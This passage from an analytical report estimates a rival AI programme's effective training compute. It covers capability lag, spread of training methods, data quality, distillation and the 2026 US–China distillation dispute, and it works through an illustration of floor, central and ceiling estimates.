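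Capability lag is measured from release dates, so it understates the leaders' advantage. GPT-4 had finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues, and Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. A company can use a method internally for half a year before the measured lag begins.

### Why a lag in capability is not a lag in methods

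A model seven months behind the frontier may come from a developer whose methods are better than the leader's. Suppose the leader's training compute grows fourfold a year and its efficiency threefold, so that its effective compute grows 12-fold. The leader then has 12^(7/12), or about 4.3, times the effective compute of a follower seven months behind. If both use the same training compute, the leader's methods must be 4.3 times as efficient as the follower's. But if the follower has only a tenth of the leader's training compute, the follower's methods must be 2.3 times as efficient as the leader's.

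The answer also depends on the assumed rate of progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to 8.6 times less effective compute, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have methods about as good as the leader's. An analyst therefore needs estimates of both developers' compute to infer from the lag how much their methods differ.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months later, having used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 11 times less. The models' capability scores in Epoch's data, 150.0 and 148.2, are well within each other's margin of error. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the gap between releases accounts for a factor of about 3, which leaves a factor of nearly 4 unexplained. Moonshot may have had better methods, or it may have trained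 on stronger models' outputs or specifically to do well on the tests. Epoch also labels its GPT-5 estimate "speculative", and it could easily be wrong by more than a factor of 4.

A secretive state with few chips could therefore have excellent methods and still look reassuringly far behind. If it then got more chips, its models could improve much faster than its past lag would suggest.

### How methods spread between companies

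Companies can rarely hide that a new approach works, because they want to sell the result. Just knowing that it works can be valuable. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one developer has shown that something is possible, others put serious effort into doing the same. Details then reach them through gossip, researchers who change jobs, and whatever the developer publishes.

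DeepSeek released R1, its replication of o1, four months after o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a very rough guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the idea within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, the method stopped being secret once others learned it existed, and most of the months that followed went into training and testing products.

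AlphaFold 2 was harder to copy. The academics who built RoseTTAFold knew the general design of Google DeepMind's system but not its exact architecture, the quantity it was trained to minimise, or its training tricks. Using roughly half the compute, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of structural accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published its full method on the day RoseTTAFold was published, 15 July 2021, so nobody knows how long the gap would have lasted.

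Companies sometimes reveal how much compute a new recipe saves. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) states that the company rebuilt the recipe for its initial training runs over nine months, changing the architecture, the optimiser and the choice of data. Meta can now reach the capability of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. It got this figure by training a series of small models, fitting a scaling law to them and comparing the compute needed for a given level of performance. The figure is therefore an extrapolation that may not hold for larger runs, and it leaves out post-training.

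Even so, an outsider who had estimated Meta's efficiency from its older models would have been wrong by a factor of ten within a year, and satellite images would not have revealed the change. Part of the improvement was catching up, since Llama 4 Maverick had been a disappointment. Muse Spark scored 155 on the Epoch index when the best public model scored just under 158. Meta had hired heavily from other AI companies before the rebuild, so it may have learned many of the methods from those hires, although the company doesn't say so.

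Moonshot AI gives a smaller figure. It credits new architecture, data and training recipes with making Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. Moonshot also describes the main architectural changes, so competitors can try them, and open developers like Moonshot therefore lose much of their advantage soon after they use it.

### Why copying rarely closes a tenfold gap

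Methods that spread this fast should help the developers with the least compute, but Epoch AI doubts that they help enough for those developers to catch up, because the leaders can copy them too. It also takes seriously the opposing argument that a shortage of chips pushes companies to find savings, and that a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. DeepSeek had far less compute than OpenAI when it developed its compact attention memory and the reinforcement-learning method GRPO.

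The opposing evidence is mostly about pay. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn between $100,000 and $200,000. Even after adjusting for living costs, the American salaries are about twice as high. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, which limits how much knowledge returns to China.

Spending on experiments is better evidence because it shows what companies do when they could copy instead. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could simply take finished methods from the leaders. Epoch AI also cites research on spillovers, which found that a 10% rise in research spending by other firms in the same industry raised a firm's market value by 2–3%. That benefit is real, but market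 value is a poor stand-in for compute, so the finding doesn't show how much of a tenfold gap copying would close.

The argument is persuasive for companies that compete openly, but weaker for a closed state programme, which can copy others' methods while keeping its own secret. Meta's experience suggests that a determined organisation with poor training methods can become ten times more efficient in under a year. But Meta had plenty of compute, and a state that already used good methods would have much less to gain.

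### A method that stayed secret for sixteen years

States have sometimes kept technical methods secret for far longer than companies do. IBM designed the cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM's designers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and gradually works out the key from how the difference carries through to the output. The designers chose the cipher's substitution tables to resist this attack.

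The National Security Agency (NSA), which advised IBM, also knew the technique. After discussions with the agency, IBM kept its reasons for the tables secret, because publishing them would have revealed a powerful attack on other countries' ciphers. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered the technique, published it in 1990, and found that DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and Its Strength Against Attacks* (1994) that the team had known the technique since 1974.

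The case shows that a product can be public for years without revealing the method behind it. Anyone could study the tables in DES. Changes to those tables had made the cipher stronger against an attack the critics didn't know, but some critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. Similarly, an open-weight model's architecture is visible, but its parameters don't show which data the developer used, in what order, or what it tried and abandoned. The case also shows that a private company can keep a secret for a long time if the government asks it to and only a few employees know.

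The case differs from model training in other ways. Differential cryptanalysis was a single idea that a few people could develop on paper and with modest computers. A training recipe combines many changes, and developers need large runs and many engineers to learn which ones work together, so more people know valuable parts of it. Few academics worked on ciphers in the mid-1970s, whereas thousands of well-funded researchers now look for better ways to train models, so somebody else is likely to find a useful method much sooner.

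The technique was also easier to keep secret because using it left no public trace. A company such as OpenAI that sells access to a better model shows everyone that a better method exists, and competitors can train on the model's outputs. A state that keeps its model for its own intelligence services avoids both problems, which would make its position more like the NSA's.

Finally, a secret training method can lose its value even if nobody else discovers it. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show that the gains from different training improvements overlap, so public researchers may find another change that brings much of the same gain. The state can adopt that change too, but its lead will shrink if the gains from the two methods overlap. Differential cryptanalysis, by contrast, remained useful against badly designed ciphers for as long as nobody else knew about it.

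A single case can't show how long a state would usually keep such a secret, and historians hear mostly about secrets that came out. Sixteen years is too pessimistic a planning assumption for AI because so many people now work on the same problems. But a programme that sells nothing, publishes nothing and rarely loses staff would keep its methods secret for longer than the few months typical of commercial AI. It could plausibly hold an advantage of a few years in a particular method, though no one has documented one in AI.

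## How much of the gain comes from data and from other developers' models

A developer with no secret algorithm can still get much more from its chips than its competitors do if it has better training data. It can collect that data, pay people to write it, or generate it with a stronger model. These gains can be as large as those from code changes, but a rival needs different things to obtain them and can lose them in different ways.

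### Five kinds of improvement

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes sorts the improvements in language models into five categories. The first is the core learning algorithm, which includes the network's design and the optimiser. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he thinks this category has brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He estimates a factor of up to 3 from mixture-of-experts designs, 1.5 from several smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and, as a guess, 2 from changes they left out, for a combined gain of up to 9 times.

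Byrnes's second category covers methods for handling long texts. The original transformer keeps a record of every earlier token in memory, and on a long document that record becomes too large for the chip to handle. A 2019 design shrank the record but made models somewhat worse, and later designs, including DeepSeek's latent attention, recovered most of the lost quality. Byrnes thinks these methods matter a great deal but can't quantify their effect. For some tasks it may be impossible to quantify, because a model that can't take in a whole program at once might fail however much compute went into training it.

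The third category is engineering for particular hardware. Byrnes thinks it could bring a 20-fold gain over a careless first version and perhaps a threefold gain even many months later, but that the total gain is limited. Most of the gain is in utilisation, which outsiders already count in training compute. One commenter on his essay listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025 and found that utilisation stayed between 30% and 55%.

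His fourth category is data, and his fifth contains changes that he doesn't think can be measured as efficiency, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning and the ability to process images. Another commenter objected that a small model with reasoning training can match a much larger one without it, and that this is an efficiency gain. The commenter is right for the purpose of estimating a rival's capability, at least on tasks that the larger model can do. The objection also makes the low total for the core algorithm a less reliable guide to the whole efficiency factor, since the largest recent gains may lie outside that category.

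How important data seems also depends on the metric. The 2024 study behind the threefold yearly rate measured loss on fixed collections of text, which Byrnes points out barely improves with better training data. Better data does improve benchmark scores, which may be one reason why estimates based on benchmarks tend to be higher.

### The case that most progress is data progress

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge writes that from his experience in the field, he can name few changes to algorithms that had a massive effect in recent years. The main one is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and even that depended on training data good enough to let a model solve some of the problems first. He also thinks that if OpenAI had trained a model the size of GPT-4 on GPT-3's dataset, even after enlarging that dataset to match, the result would have been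 substantially worse on every benchmark. Nobody released such a model, so people credit GPT-4's improvement to scale.

Spending on data gives his view some support. According to Millidge, Scale AI and Surge AI, which produce and label training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI companies as far as he could tell. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated environments for reinforcement learning. Companies are unlikely to pay so much for data that doesn't work, but an outsider can't tell from the price how much compute the data saves.

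In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han combined public model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 to estimate gains in compute efficiency. They scored their small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a 12-fold efficiency gain, while updating the model recipe over the same period gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, which is a fairer comparison because the gains multiply, data accounts for about two thirds of the total and the recipe for one third.

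When Patel and Han changed both together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the two gains overlap, much like those from the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

The choice of test can greatly affect how datasets compare. The Pile, a well-known dataset from 22 sources, did surprisingly worse than the older collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and by a wide margin. Patel and Han suspect that its patents, court opinions and scientific papers are of little help with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A state that wanted a model for chemistry might find The Pile more useful.

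The experiment supports Millidge's conclusion but doesn't test most of his explanation. Nearly all the datasets were selected from the same web scrapes, whereas he emphasises expert-written answers and synthetic data (training text generated by a model). Including those could raise the share due to data, while testing larger models could lower it, because some changes to the recipe only help at scale. Epoch AI finds the argument for data plausible but notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, so those two sources can't explain all of it.

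### What it takes to rebuild GPT-2

A recent replication of GPT-2 allows a rough check. In 2019, OpenAI trained the model on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has since built nanochat, an open-source project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it takes three hours on eight H100 chips and costs $73. The cost has therefore fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, which Byrnes divides as follows:

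600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (hardware-specific engineering) × 8 (better data)

Only the factors of 5 and 8 are gains in algorithmic efficiency. Together they make a 40-fold gain, or 1.7-fold a year. An analyst who attributed the whole fall in cost to better methods would get 2.5-fold a year.

Byrnes presents the split as a plausibility check. His hardware figure comes from Epoch AI's price trends, and the other numbers are his guesses. The yearly rate is less sensitive to errors than the individual factors. For instance, Gundlach puts the improvement in hardware at about 10-fold by 2024. Using that figure instead of Byrnes's 6-fold would leave 24-fold for algorithms and data together, which is still 1.6-fold a year. The NanoGPT speedrun improved at the same pace, although it held the data fixed. All of this concerns a very small model by current standards, without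 post-training.

Gundlach disagrees with Byrnes and Millidge about what made the newer data better. OpenAI's dataset for GPT-2 was small, and the company is thought to have trained on it about ten times over, for a total of roughly 100 billion tokens. In an earlier replication, Karpathy made only one pass through FineWeb-Edu, a modern collection of educational web pages. He matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, with fewer than 30 billion tokens, and the smallest GPT-2 with fewer than 10 billion.

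That looks like a threefold to tenfold saving from better data, but OpenAI could have avoided much of the waste by gathering more text of the same quality, repeating it less and choosing the right amount for each model. Gundlach suspects that better quality alone saved only twofold to fourfold, and sums up his view as "it is not the data, but how you use it". He agrees more with Millidge about specialised tests such as FrontierMath, where targeted data should help most.

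Every developer now knows the simple advice to avoid repeating a small dataset, but a good dataset is much harder for a rival to obtain.

### Learning from a stronger model

The quickest way to make good data is often to have a better model write it. Google researchers described the original form of distillation in 2015. In it, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible answer. These carry more information than the correct answer alone, because they also show which wrong answers were nearly right. A company that sells access to its model usually returns only text, so outsiders train on that instead. People now call both methods distillation.

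A developer can generate synthetic data with its own largest model instead of another developer's. It can also let a model reason at length, then train it to reach the same answers with less reasoning. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from games against itself. In such cases, data and algorithms are hard to separate because the training method produces the data.

Distillation can inflate estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer uses the outputs of a 10²⁵ FLOP teacher model to train an equally good student with 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer looks ten times as efficient if the analyst counts only the student's compute, but the two models together took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer could not have built the student without the teacher. Generating the outputs adds almost nothing to that total. If the teacher has 100 billion active parameters, generating 100 billion tokens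 takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2% of its training compute.

The tenfold figure correctly describes what the follower can build with its own chips while it has a teacher model. It is a misleading measure of the follower's methods, and it would overstate what the follower could do without the teacher.

Distillation can also keep measured efficiency rising even when nobody improves the distillation method. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that the invention of distillation should have produced a single jump. Byrnes replied that teacher models keep improving, so a student of a given size improves too. Part of the measured catch-up progress may therefore be the leading developers' progress passing to others, and it would slow if the leaders stopped releasing better models.

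### How much compute distillation saves

An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's 2018 language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and Epoch AI reports that training it took 3% of the compute Google used to train BERT. That is a more than 30-fold reduction if the compute used to train BERT itself is excluded from DistilBERT's total.

Modern evidence is messier. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, roughly 4 billion tokens, to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI gives their scores on MATH, GPQA and AIME, another set of competition problems:

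| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

No student in the table matches the teacher on any of the three tests. The student with 7 billion parameters comes close on MATH but falls 22 points short on GPQA, which requires more knowledge. In Epoch AI's analysis, Anson Ho finds that distillation reduced the initial training compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH.

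Two broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, and so with about a sixth of the compute. Its developers used distillation among other techniques, so Ho treats a sixfold saving as the upper limit for distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the saving in training compute may differ from the saving in parameters, and the mini models do worse on tests of factual recall.

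Based on this patchy evidence, Ho guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute several-fold but doesn't close it. He would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same breadth.

The benefit of training on another model's outputs may be shrinking. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert and Brand argue that a teacher's outputs help most early in post-training, when a model learns to imitate worked examples. Most of the new capability now comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model has to make its own attempts. A large run involves tens of millions of attempts, and paying a leading closed model to grade each one would be slow and extremely expensive. They conclude that Chinese companies might gain a few months in a particular field from distillation. Both work on open models, and Lambert opposes restrictions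 on distillation, so they are not neutral. Their technical point is consistent with Ho's view that followers still have to do the reinforcement learning themselves.

### The dispute of 2026

American companies began publishing evidence of distillation by Chinese competitors early in the year. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models.

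On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse those three companies, together with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data, just as a count of training compute can leave out the compute used to produce the data.

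The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list as written can't explain R1's first success. The advisory's summary also claims significantly shorter development times and lower costs but doesn't quantify either.

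Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, had reached a more cautious conclusion in April. She sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and warns against assuming that Chinese progress rests only on theft. The millions of exchanges show that the companies considered the data worth having, but not how much worse their models would have been without it.

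The Chinese government rejected the accusation the next day. China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that the accusation had no factual or legal basis, that developers everywhere use distillation, and that American companies' own reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength".

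The Ministry of Commerce had offered a more specific argument in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), it pointed to the extremely short interval between American and Chinese releases, which seems to leave little time for copying. This is weak evidence, because distillation can be quick. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens of a teacher model's output takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which 1,000 H100s can complete in less than a day. A company could finish its initial training run first and add the teacher's data shortly before release. The short interval does suggest that Chinese companies did most of the earlier work themselves.

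### What this means for an outside estimate

An analyst who wants to allow for distillation needs two efficiency factors, one with access to the teacher model and one without. Suppose a rival's models match those that other developers trained with five times the compute, and distillation accounts for a factor of three. If the teacher's owner cuts off access, the rival's advantage on its next model could fall to about 1.7-fold. The rival would keep its existing models and any data it had already collected, so the loss would appear gradually as the leading developers released better models.

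Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as companies got better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The first signs of this appeared in November. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with new limits on renting foreign data centres, were delaying models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Because both restrictions tightened at about the same time, the delays don't show how much losing access to a teacher model matters. Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown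 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Distillation alone doesn't take a follower past its teacher, so any lead has to come from the follower's own work, such as its reinforcement learning. Evidence of heavy distillation should therefore raise an analyst's estimate of how closely a rival can follow, but do much less to raise the estimate of how far the rival could secretly pull ahead.

Distilling a closed foreign model leaves traces. NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and for subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest. Chinese companies make detection harder by spreading requests across resellers and proxy services. Most of the evidence is in the logs of the companies whose models are being distilled, but some is public. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that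 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes an earlier Reuters review that found the same practice among military researchers in more than 80 papers and patents. Such reviews can only find work that has been made public.

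A student model's outputs can also suggest which model it learned from. Some models from other developers identify themselves as Claude, and researchers can compare which words different models overuse. Epoch AI describes one such comparison, which suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, but isn't sure how much weight to give it. Outsiders can't run this test on a model that a state keeps to itself.

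A state that wanted to avoid leaving traces could download an open-weight model and use it as a teacher on its own computers, where no foreign company would see the requests. The teacher would usually be some months behind the best closed models, but that may matter less than it seems. Lambert and Brand note that researchers have repeatedly failed to show that the strongest model makes the best teacher, and that a leading open dataset of worked reasoning still comes from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model.

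Private data is harder still to detect. Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two public model families from 2023 on HellaSwag with roughly a tenth of the compute, without any distillation. Byrnes suspects the reason is Gopher's data, which included about 20 times as much text from books as the public models' data did, presumably because Google had scanned so many. But DeepMind may have had better methods, and Byrnes couldn't tell which explanation was right even with three published recipes to compare. A government has its own archives, laboratories and staff, and could have its experts write training examples without hiring a data company whose revenue outsiders can track. It could also steal data. Toner describes an April 2026 breach in which hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies.

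A state could also train a large teacher model itself. Training it would take so much power and so many chips that satellites might well reveal the site. The student models would need far fewer chips, and the state could train them somewhere else, using data from the teacher that fits on a few hard drives. An analyst who found only the second site and applied a normal efficiency factor to its chips would underestimate the models it produced. The analyst could correct the error by also counting the teacher's compute, but only if they knew that the two sites were connected.

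## Bounding a rival's effective compute from outside

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how efficient a secret AI programme's methods are. An analyst can still bound a rival's efficiency by starting from a model that outsiders have tested and estimating how much the rival's methods could have improved since. The floor assumes the rival has only methods that it or others have already shown to work. The central estimate assumes its methods have kept improving at the usual pace, and the ceiling allows for faster improvement.

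### Measuring the last tested model

The method requires a model's test scores and at least a rough estimate of its training compute. On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, capability equals k ln F + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of the recipe. Subtracting k ln F from a model's capability gives b. Dividing the difference between two models' b values by k gives the natural logarithm of the ratio of their efficiencies.

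OpenAI's models show how this works. GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 on that scale, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. GPT-5, from August 2025, has a capability of 2.65 and took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵. With k at 0.168, the extra compute explains about 0.19 of the 1.05-unit rise, which leaves 0.858 for better methods:

e^(0.858 / 0.168) ≈ 165

GPT-5 therefore used its compute about 165 times as efficiently as GPT-4, a gain of roughly 8-fold a year. The result is sensitive to k. Values from the separate Llama families range from 0.12 to 0.20, which gives a total gain between 60-fold and 2,000-fold, or 5.5-fold to 24-fold a year. The compute figure for GPT-5 is also speculative. Even so, the estimated pace for OpenAI is close to the 10-fold a year that Anson Ho guesses for the whole field.

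An analyst should estimate the compute of the old run and the new one in the same way, because only their ratio matters. If the analyst assumes too high a utilisation for both, the old model seems less compute-efficient than it was and the new run seems larger than it was, so the two errors cancel. They don't cancel if one estimate comes from satellite images and the other from a published token count.

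### The floor

A rival can reuse the recipe of its last tested model and copy whatever other developers have published, which sets a floor on its algorithmic efficiency. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025, scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index after about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Since then, a competent developer with the same compute and similar data should have been able to reach about the same score. New papers and tests of new models raise the floor, and little can lower it except evidence that an earlier test was misleading.

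The floor depends on which models the analyst accepts as evidence. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for lucky guesses. Between early 2023 and early 2025, the compute it needed fell 50-fold among the ten main developers, but close to 8,000-fold when they included small developers. Some of the smallest models may owe their scores to distillation from a larger model or to training on questions like those in the test. A result that several developers have matched, or one with a public recipe, is a safer basis for the floor.

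Developers sometimes do much worse than the floor. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 on the Epoch index with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145, a difference within the margin of error, with about a hundredth of the compute. The floor is therefore what a competent rival could have achieved with its compute. Assuming that the rival achieved it is safer for a government making plans, but the rival may have done worse.

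Published papers are also becoming a poorer source. In Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, named a pullback in open research as one of the constraints on the industry. The less developers publish, the further a lower bound based on papers will fall below what they can do.

Any state can download the best open-weight model, so that model sets a minimum for a rival's capability regardless of the rival's compute. In the first half of 2026, it was about four months behind the leading model.

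### The central estimate

To estimate a new run's effective compute, the analyst multiplies its compute by the expected improvement in methods since the last tested model. The usual starting point is Ho's guess in Epoch AI's newsletter that methods improve 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

A rival with few chips may improve its algorithmic efficiency a little faster than the leaders do. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that efficiency rose about 6-fold a year when they tracked the most capable models, and about 9-fold, with estimates from 3 to 40, when they tracked the models with the best training recipes, whatever their size. A developer that can't buy more compute has a stronger reason to pursue the best recipes.

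The assumed rate of efficiency gain should be lower once the estimate passes the best public model, because the rival then has no stronger public model to learn from. Some gains also grow with scale, so the analyst should be wary of applying an efficiency factor measured on a small model to a run a hundred times larger.

A test of a newer model is the best evidence, and even a few months can matter. A Qwen3 model that Alibaba released in April 2025 scored 139 on the Epoch index. The July version, with the same number of parameters and estimated training compute, scored 145. This six-point gain is nearly half of what the leading reasoning models typically gain in a year. It probably came from post-training, which is barely counted in such compute estimates.

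Without a newer model to test, the analyst has to rely on indirect signs. Researchers who join from a leading developer bring its methods with them, so many such hires should raise the central estimate, as Meta's rebuilt recipe suggests. The estimate should also reflect how much compute the rival has for experiments, because a programme that needs every chip for its final runs can copy methods but has little chance to test its own. These signs indicate which way to move the estimate, but they are hard to convert into a factor. An analyst might reasonably move from 10-fold to 15-fold on strong evidence of hiring, but there is no published basis for the size of that adjustment.

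### The ceiling

The ceiling allows for faster progress than usual and for a single model that turned out unusually well. The allowance for an unusually good model can be large, since models from the same developer differ 41-fold in efficiency between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Both allowances matter more for a rival that nobody has tested recently, because the analyst is less likely to notice that it has moved ahead.

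A government, unlike other outsiders, can ask its own country's companies in confidence what their unpublished methods achieve. If one of them has a secret recipe five times as efficient as the best public one, the rival's researchers could have found something similar, so the upper bound on the rival's efficiency should be at least that high. If several companies with far more compute than the rival have searched for years and none has found more than a threefold gain over public methods, a 50-fold secret advantage for the rival becomes harder to believe.

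This evidence is still imperfect because the companies hire from the same pool and read the same papers, so they could all have missed the same idea. They may also count faster hardware as better methods, the mistake Byrnes suspects in Amodei's figure. A government would do better to have them train small models with the old and new recipes and compare the results than to accept an executive's number.

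### An illustration with a run of 10²⁶ FLOP

The following numbers are invented to show how the uncertainties combine. An analyst estimates that a rival used 10²⁶ FLOP for a new training run, with a 90% range of a factor of 2 in either direction. The rival's last tested model is one year old. Efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. In units of the tested model's methods, the new run's effective compute is then

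10²⁶ × 10 = 10²⁷ FLOP

Both errors are factors, so it is natural to treat them as lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the errors are also independent, the variances of the logarithms add up. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either way and an 80% range extends 1.282, which gives these standard deviations in powers of ten:

compute: log₁₀ 2 / 1.645 = 0.183

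efficiency: log₁₀ 5 / 1.282 = 0.545

together: √(0.183² + 0.545²) = 0.575

The 80% range for effective compute therefore extends a factor of 10^(1.282 × 0.575), or about 5.5, in either direction, from 1.8 × 10²⁶ to 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency accounts for 0.545² / 0.575², or about 90%, of the variance.

Knowing the rival's compute exactly would narrow the range for its effective compute only from a factor of 5.5 to a factor of 5, while knowing its efficiency exactly would narrow it to 1.7. Testing a model only six months old would narrow the range to about 2.6, so one recent test would help far more than better satellite images.

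The 80% range is about 0.57 units wide on the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, roughly what the best models gain in a year. They also found that a model's capability predicts fairly well how long a task it can complete, measured in human working time. By their formula, a model at the top of the range could handle tasks about eight times as long as a model at the bottom could. That range is wide for a government to plan around, but it still excludes many possibilities.

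The analyst can get a ceiling by adding the variation between a developer's own models. If the new model varies as much as the 41-fold spread implies, the 80% range widens to a factor of 12 in either direction, and its top reaches 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Its bottom falls to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than the rival could get by repeating its old recipe, so the floor of 10²⁶ is the better lower limit. The ceiling is probably somewhat too high, because companies test their flagship models more carefully than the many small models in that dataset.

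### When efficiency is not the largest unknown

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The slowest published rate is the 1.6-fold a year that Gundlach found for small models with fixed data. He gave no range, so the table uses an assumed 80% range of 1 (no progress) to 2.6. The two-year rows apply the same unknown rate to both years.

| Rate of progress | Time unseen | 90% error in compute | Central estimate (FLOP) | 80% range (FLOP) | Efficiency's share of variance |
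|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× (2–50) | 1 year | factor of 2 | 10²⁷ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ to 5.5 × 10²⁷ | 90% |
| 10× (2–50) | 2 years | factor of 2 | 10²⁸ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ to 2.6 × 10²⁹ | 97% |
| 1.6× (1–2.6) | 1 year | factor of 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 43% |
| 1.6× (1–2.6) | 2 years | factor of 2 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 8.7 × 10²⁵ to 7.6 × 10²⁶ | 75% |
| 10× (2–50) | 1 year | factor of 10 | 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 45% |

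After two years at the faster rate, the top of the range is nearly 700 times the bottom, and the estimate is close to useless. The estimate is somewhat better if progress varies independently from year to year, because a fast year can then offset a slow one, which narrows the range from a factor of 26 either way to a factor of 10.

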